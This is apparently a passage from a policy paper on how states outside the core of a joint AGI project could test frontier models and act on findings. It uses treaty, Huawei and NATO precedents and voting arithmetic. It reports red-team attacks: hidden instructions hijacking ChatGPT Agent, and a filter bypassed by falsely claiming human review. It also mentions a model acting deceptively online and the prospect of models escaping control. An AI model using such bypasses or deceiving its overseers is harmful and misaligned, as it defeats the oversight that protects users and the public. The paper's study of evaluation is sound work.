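The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 treats its members much more equally. Its monitoring system, planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, records ground shaking, sound in the oceans and air, and traces of radioactive material. A centre in Vienna makes the raw recordings available to every member state, along with its own analysis. Many states run national data centres where their scientists can reanalyse the recordings, while others rely mainly on the Vienna centre's analysis. The Vienna centre locates and describes an event, but the treaty leaves states to judge whether it was a nuclear test.

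This meant that any member could check the evidence for itself, so states without nuclear weapons no longer had to take a nuclear power's word for what had happened. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, even though the system was far from complete and the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. A station in Canada later detected radioactive xenon that fitted the test.

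Some of these states had helped to design the system. Sweden, which has no nuclear weapons, proposed an international group of seismic experts in the 1970s, and the group practised exchanging data for years before governments negotiated the treaty. The joint tests of AI models could prove useful in the same way, although no decision has yet been based on their results. The treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The stations operate anyway, but on-site inspections, which are more intrusive, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

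Seismic monitoring works because an explosion sends waves across borders whether or not the government responsible agrees. A model on the core's servers sends out no such signal, so outer-tier states would get only the data that the core released. Seismologists also have well-understood ways to tell most explosions from earthquakes, whereas nobody has an established signature for a deceptive model. Finally, seismologists can keep analyzing an old recording, but an AI evaluator who sees something odd in a transcript usually wants to ask the model another question, which takes continued access.

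Sharing the raw data is also riskier, because someone might learn to make a bioweapon from the transcript of a successful bioweapons test, whereas no one can learn to build a bomb from a seismic record. A joint project could still copy the rule that every member gets the same evidence at the same time and may draw its own conclusion, at least for tests whose transcripts are not dangerous.

### National teams or one pooled institute?

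States could get the same ability far more cheaply by sharing an institute. Ten states paying £6.6 million a year each could together match AISI's budget of £66 million. If they spent that money separately, they would have ten institutes of about Canada's size, and each would have to pay for its own security team and find its own virologist. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) thought it might be wasteful for every country to set up an institute, and mentioned regional ones as an alternative.

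National teams could work more independently than a pooled institute, which would have to agree on priorities and might never run the test that a member with an unusual worry wanted. A mistake by the pooled institute might also affect every member. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes avoid all duplication, and the danger is greatest in a young field whose methods nobody has fully validated.

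A national team is independent only if it can keep working without the core's goodwill. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles in the network's joint tests, and found that those who controlled a test's design but not its infrastructure were at most partly independent. The study relied on published documents, which show who controlled what but not whether anyone softened a finding. Still, it suggests that ten small teams using accounts supplied by the core could be less independent than one pooled institute with its own computers. Even rich governments accept this kind of dependence. HM Treasury says Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

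Staff can depend on the developer too. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its scientific leaders have experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This background helps make them good at the job, and it has not stopped AISI from reporting faults in every leading model. But staff would be more tempted to go easy on a future employer if a joint project were the only place building the most advanced models. A small national team could also lose its two best people to the project and be unable to test anything for a year. A pooled institute could pay better and offer a longer career, which would make it easier to impose a waiting period before staff moved to the project.

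The best arrangement for most outer-tier states is probably a pooled institute that runs the tests, plus a handful of experts in each capital who can read the full transcripts and rescore them. Each state should also be able to order a set number of tests each year without the others' approval. The network's third exercise worked a little like this, since members analysed Singapore's results in their own languages. The cost would be modest, but each capital that received the transcripts would add a risk of leaks. The experts could catch a bad interpretation, but they would have trouble noticing a danger that the institute had never tested for.

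## When would a bad finding change what the project does?

Suppose a pooled institute tests for the right danger and finds that a model the core is about to release deceives its operators. The finding is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Decision theorists measure this usefulness as the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after seeing a result instead of before. Even a very accurate test has no value to someone who would make the same choice whatever it showed.

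### What a test is worth

For a state, the calculation is:

value of a test = (expected outcome if the state chooses after seeing the result) − (expected outcome of its best choice without the test)

In the earlier illustration, a model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and tests catch 60% of flaws and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If a state gains 1 by admitting a sound model to its market, loses 5 by admitting a flawed one, and gets 0 by refusing, then admitting an untested model is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so the state admits it. With a test, the state refuses the model after an alarm and admits it otherwise, which is worth 0.855 × 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.655 on average, so the test is worth the difference, 0.255.

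This assumes that a state is safe once it has refused a model. But if the model can do harm from abroad, four of the five units of harm might reach the state anyway. The state would then still lose an average of 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 from models it refuses after an alarm, and the value of the test would fall to 0.655 − 0.24 − 0.4 = 0.015. If all five units would reach it, the state would do slightly better to admit the model even after an alarm, and the test would have no value.

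The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds. If a state learns that a model leaks its citizens' data or gives them bad medical advice, it can act alone by keeping the model out of the country. But the state gains little from learning that a model might escape its developers' control unless it can also affect what happens abroad.

### What could the state do with a bad finding?

None of the obvious responses requires training rights, though some require things that most outer-tier states would not have.

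| Response | Later member | Non-member in good standing | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote against deployment | Yes | Probably not | Its share is tiny |
| Publish the finding | If the access terms allow it | If the access terms allow it | Others may not believe it |
| Refuse the model at home | Yes | Yes | Some harm crosses borders |
| Withhold money | Its next purchase of equity | No | Someone else may buy the equity |
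| Withhold chips or sites | If it supplies any | If it supplies any | Few outer-tier states do |
| Leave | Yes | Yes, by giving up its good standing | It loses the benefits and still faces the risk |
| Prepare defences | Yes | Yes | It needs to know the details |

Chips would be the most powerful of these, but in MacAskill's design most of the important suppliers are founders and the data centres are on founders' territory. The exception is Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips but could join only as a later member. MacAskill lists threats that other countries could make, such as withholding chip-making equipment or closing their markets to American AI, but he intends these to bring the United States into the project. A country that promised a steady supply of chips in return for its place would have to break that promise to use the threat again.

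Preparing defences is perhaps the most dependable response, because a state can do it without anyone else's consent. If its scientists find that a model is unusually good at breaking into hospital software, the state can fix its hospitals' software before it is attacked. It could not do this if the core let the scientists report only that the model was dangerous, and not how.

A state with training rights could also retrain the model or build one it trusted more. Without those rights, a state has to get the core to make any change to the model itself.

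### Counting the votes

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. The project reserves 10% for countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the vote.

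If all of the equity carries votes, the founders have 67%, just over the two-thirds they need. If they all agree, they could deploy a model over the objections of every other country. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, each has 1.875 points, and losing one would leave the remaining founders with 65.1%, too little to deploy without outer-tier votes. An outer-tier state with a bad finding would therefore need to persuade one founder and the whole outer tier.

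Persuading the whole outer tier would be hard. The project would divide half of the reserved equity equally among countries and the other half by population. If 180 countries with 7.5 billion people shared it, a country of ten million would hold about 0.03 points. That country would also have no seat on the board of governors, which admits only countries with more than 1% of the investment.

Some of the equity would probably carry no votes. Companies may buy part of the 23%, but they cannot vote. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members get and non-members don't, which suggests that the reserved 10% doesn't vote either. It doesn't specify whether non-voting equity still counts towards the total, and the balance changes a good deal if it doesn't count.

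| Equity that carries no vote | United States | Other founders | Outer tier | Who could block a deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% | The whole outer tier with one smaller founder |
| The reserved 10 points | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% | The whole outer tier with four smaller founders |
| The reserved 10 points and 12 that companies have bought | 66.7% | 19.2% | 14.1% | Only the United States |
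| The 23 points for sale, before anyone buys them | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | Only the United States |

Once 22 points of equity carry no vote, the United States has 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds. It might even start in that position, before later members have bought any equity. The treaty could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity. The United States would then always need 14.67 points from other countries.

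MacAskill's summary of the design also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, a condition his draft treaty omits. With nine founders, four could then block a deployment however much equity the others held. This would restrain the United States more reliably than the equity vote does, but outer-tier states could take part only by lobbying.

The timing of a finding matters as much as the voting shares. The project needs two-thirds in favour to release a model, so enough doubters can block it. After the release, withdrawing the model requires a winning vote, and the United States can defeat any motion with its 52%, so a finding that could have blocked the release may not be enough to reverse it.

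Starting a training run and using a model internally are not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably approve both alone. The responsible scaling policy might restrict them, since it must be approved by two-thirds of the votes. But enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement of the policy against itself.

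### The case that access only looks like oversight

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (August 2026), argues that access to frontier models does not address the technology's risks, and that doing so requires a say in how developers train the models, who oversees them and how fast the work goes. The paper is about Sweden, and mostly about access to use models such as Mythos 5, but its point also applies to access for testing. AISI saw Mythos 5 act deceptively on the live internet, but only Anthropic could decide whether to change the training that had produced the model.

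They propose a partnership like the one in the Oxford Martin blueprint, in which mid-sized countries train frontier models together. They concede that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and that nobody has yet shown that the most promising methods of training across distant sites work at the largest scale. They also concede that such a partnership would not favour safety by default. Their argument identifies the problem well but offers little help to a state that has already given up frontier training or could never have afforded it.

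Critics of evaluation as a safety strategy also worry that evaluators who depend on the developer's goodwill for access have a reason to soften their findings, or to complain privately when they should complain in public. A state's scientists might feel this pressure more than private evaluators do, because the core could take away their country's trade benefits as well as their access.

Access can also lend the project legitimacy. If scientists from thirty countries have examined a model, the core can announce that they did, and few people will read the caveats in their reports. The value-of-information calculation leaves this out because it covers only a single decision-maker, who never loses by having more information since they can ignore it. But a state can lose by taking part in a test if other governments relax as a result. It should at least insist that the core may not mention the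 evaluation publicly without publishing the scientists' own conclusion.

The critics' most serious objection concerns the burden of proof. If the core may release a model unless outsiders show that it is dangerous, every weakness in the tests works in the core's favour. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, but under this rule it is enough to permit release. The draft treaty's two-thirds vote is better in principle, because those who want to deploy must win the vote. But it helps little if the founders vote together and treat the absence of a bad finding as sufficient reason to deploy.

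Defenders of evaluation can reply that laws need evaluators. A legislature can more easily forbid the release of dangerous models if someone already knows how to test for the danger. The EU's powers over AI developers would be of little use if nobody could carry out the evaluations. This is a reasonable argument for learning to evaluate models, but it implies that most of the benefit depends on a later law or treaty.

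### What government testers have changed

Findings from outside testers have already led a developer to fix its product. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer and browse websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

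AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their restrictions, and the reasoning of the models that monitored users. The teams met roughly weekly. AISI attacked the system, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked generally, and developing one set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

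Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got past an early filter by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

These accounts come from the companies, but both governments supported them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements, and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its evaluations benefited from in-depth access. So access does sometimes lead to changes.

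However, the companies wanted to fix these flaws, could do so without giving up a product, and had no reason to doubt the evidence, since they could repeat the attacks. Neither company mentions delaying a release. AISI's work with OpenAI continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. There seems to be no public case of an outside evaluator's finding stopping the release of a frontier model, although a company might postpone a launch without saying why.

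The closest case is the American export order of June 2026, which took two models away from every customer after a report that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Unlike the states joining this project, the American government could give the developer, Anthropic, an order. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the reason given for the order proved overstated, so the episode also shows the damage a mistaken finding can do when someone has the power to act on it.

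### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain once had deep access to a foreign company's technology and the power to reject that technology. In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 held the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. They could read the source code, the human-readable form of the programs in Huawei's equipment.

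An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The Board reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) assured the government that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. But in its report on 2017–18, the board said that it could give "only limited assurance", and it repeated this in 2019 after finding further serious problems in the way Huawei wrote its software. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the 2019 report ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects. This suggests that the board was not looking for a political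 excuse to exclude Huawei.

The centre went on to evaluate 42 products and four larger network installations in 2019. It also wrote five reports on whether the software running in the equipment matched the source code its analysts had read, much as an outer-tier state would want to know whether the core was using the model that state had tested. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) nevertheless found limited progress on the faults, judged Huawei's repair plans inadequate, and again offered only limited assurance.

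The government had already acted when that report came out in September 2020. In January, it barred "high-risk" suppliers from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limited their share of the rest to 35%. The centre's findings may have encouraged these restrictions. In July, it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the July decision to new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips based on American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer guarantee the security of equipment built with untested substitutes. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision, though the NCSC had led the government's technical work on Huawei for years and knew what the centre had found.

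This is mixed evidence for an outer-tier state. The evaluators worked in a centre that the company owned and still criticised it year after year, which counts against the idea that dependence always softens findings. It probably helped that the Board answered to the British government and that the company wanted to keep selling in Britain. But the two reports of limited assurance, in 2018 and 2019, did not lead to a ban, while an American decision about chips quickly did.

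Even then, Britain gave broadband companies longer to stop buying Huawei equipment, because an immediate ban might have left them dependent on a single supplier. A state dealing with a joint AGI project might have no other supplier, so it would lose more by refusing the model than Britain lost by refusing Huawei.

The centre did get individual faults repaired. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports sustained progress on these in 2020, including the replacement of circuit boards that had outdated components, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. It also reports that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre tested. A treaty should give the outer tier full freedom to choose what it tests, so that the core can't narrow that freedom later in a contract.

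### Consultation without a veto in NATO

NATO's members without nuclear weapons had to rely on American ones for their defence, and many would have suffered terribly if anyone had used nuclear weapons. In 1954, Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2023) describes the thirty years of argument that followed about what consultation should mean.

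The United States would not accept a veto because it feared that an enemy could paralyse the alliance by cutting off one member or one line of communication, and that even the possibility of this would weaken deterrence. The Europeans saw arguments on both sides. A veto might stop the Americans from starting a nuclear war in Europe, but if every ally had one, the Soviet Union might doubt that NATO would use its nuclear weapons at all. In 1962 the allies agreed to consult if time allowed, but did not settle how. Proposals for a jointly owned nuclear force, which would have given West Germany some control, were never carried out.

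The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, offered information instead. In 1965 he proposed a small committee of defence ministers to discuss nuclear planning. So many countries wanted to join that the alliance created a larger committee with a working group of five inside it, and chose the fifth member, Turkey, by lot. At the group's first meeting in February 1966, the ministers questioned the Americans, who explained how they assessed threats and chose targets. McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years.

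*The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a secret analysis for the US State Department, examined whether consultation would satisfy the allies. German officials had repeatedly said it was not enough and that they wanted shared ownership of the weapons, but they had pressed for this less and less since the committee began. Besides the committee, Hughes credited the decline to a reduced fear of war and opposition from other allies. He thought a permanent committee might well meet Germany's remaining concerns. This could be seen as a success for consultation, but an outer-tier state might also read it as a warning that being consulted can weaken its own demand for control.

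The alliance made the committee permanent in December 1966 as the Nuclear Planning Group. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the group now includes every ally except France and makes decisions on policy, planning and exercises by consensus. The United States keeps what NATO calls "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe. So the non-nuclear allies help shape the plans but cannot stop the United States from using its own weapons.

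In 1968, NATO also agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the allies most directly affected by the use of nuclear weapons. These included the countries where the weapons would be used or launched from, and those supplying the warheads or delivery systems. A joint AGI project could adopt a similar rule. If a model mainly served users in one country, or controlled its power grid, that country's finding might count for more than a less affected state's.

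Some allies had more power than the formal rules gave them because they hosted American weapons. Italy insisted that the nuclear weapons based there could not be used without its authorisation, and the United States gave way. In the 1980s, American cruise missiles in Europe were meant to leave their bases before firing, which required the host country's cooperation. An American report called this an "effective potential veto". Most outer-tier states would host no data centres and would have nothing comparable.

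Influence also brings responsibility, which a government may not want. In the 1950s, some Danish officials worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence nuclear decisions, they would press the government to oppose any use of the weapons. An outer-tier government that had tested a model and failed to object would share the blame if the model did harm, so some governments might prefer not to know about a model's risks.

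The American case against a veto was mainly about time. NATO might have had minutes to respond to an attack, whereas a project can usually wait a month before releasing a model, so the comparison is less discouraging than it looks. The core could still claim that a rival was about to overtake it, but it would have to justify that claim each time. No one knows whether consultation would have changed an American decision to use the weapons, because the occasion never arose.

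### Tying findings to decisions

A treaty could attach consequences to a bad finding in several ways. The time limits and numbers in this table are only examples.

| Remedy | What happens after a bad finding | What the core would object to | What might limit abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to publish | The state tells the public | Disclosure of secrets and exaggerated claims | A short wait for security flaws; the core may add a reply |
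| Duty to reply | The core answers in writing within ten days | Trivial findings could swamp its staff | A minimum standard of evidence |
| Escalation | The finding goes to the board, then to heads of government | Technical disputes would become diplomatic ones | Scientists from both sides meet first |
| Delay | If three states object, the release waits 30 days | Rivals could use the delay to catch up | One delay per model, ending early if a repeat test finds nothing |
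| Veto | The release cannot go ahead | A hostile or greedy state could hold the project to ransom | States can use it only together |

Publication works best when outsiders can check the finding or already trust the people who made it. The core's worry about secrets is fair for an attack that anyone could copy, but OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found, so delaying publication by a week or two would often be enough. Publication would work less well for a finding that a model is loyal to the core's governments, because those governments would dispute it, no outsider could repeat the test, and the public would have to choose whom to believe.

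A duty to reply would take little effort to meet and would at least put the core's reasons on record. But the Huawei case shows that a reply may not be enough, since Huawei responded with repair plans that the Board judged inadequate. It would help more if a finding automatically went to the project's governors when the core didn't reply or an agreed panel thought the reply was poor. Under the current draft, most small states could not raise a finding with the governors themselves, so the treaty would have to let any state with testing rights address them.

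The core has most reason to fear politically motivated findings when they can delay a release. A state in a trade dispute might claim to find a flaw in every new model, or a state friendly to a rival power might object to give the rival another month. Requiring several states to object reduces this danger and also filters out honest mistakes. Suppose ten teams test a sound model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a needless delay is about 40% if one alarm can delay the release, but only about 1% if it takes three.

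Requiring three alarms misses few flaws if the tests are good. When each team has a 60% chance of catching a flaw, at least three of the ten will catch it about 99% of the time. When each has only a 20% chance, at least three will catch it 32% of the time, and at least one will catch it 89% of the time. A high threshold therefore suits dangers that testers understand well, but it would let through subtle flaws that only one unusually skilled team can find. To catch those, the treaty could let a single team trigger a repeat test, but not a delay.

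These figures hold only if the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same pooled institute, ten alarms are no stronger evidence than one. Allied governments might also agree in advance to object together, and a large enough alliance could meet any threshold. Requiring evidence that another team can check, such as a log of a model breaking out of its sandbox, is better protection.

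A veto for each outer-tier state is probably unrealistic. The United States refused one to its closest allies in NATO, and a single government could sell its consent for money or trade concessions. A collective veto would take only a small change to MacAskill's draft. If major decisions needed 68% of all equity instead of two-thirds, and the outer tier could vote its full 33%, the founders' 67% would no longer be enough. The outer tier could then stop a release, but only if its members voted almost unanimously, which they would rarely do over a technical finding. A 30-day delay that three states could trigger would be easier to use, and the United States would have less reason to refuse it because the founders could still release the model afterward.
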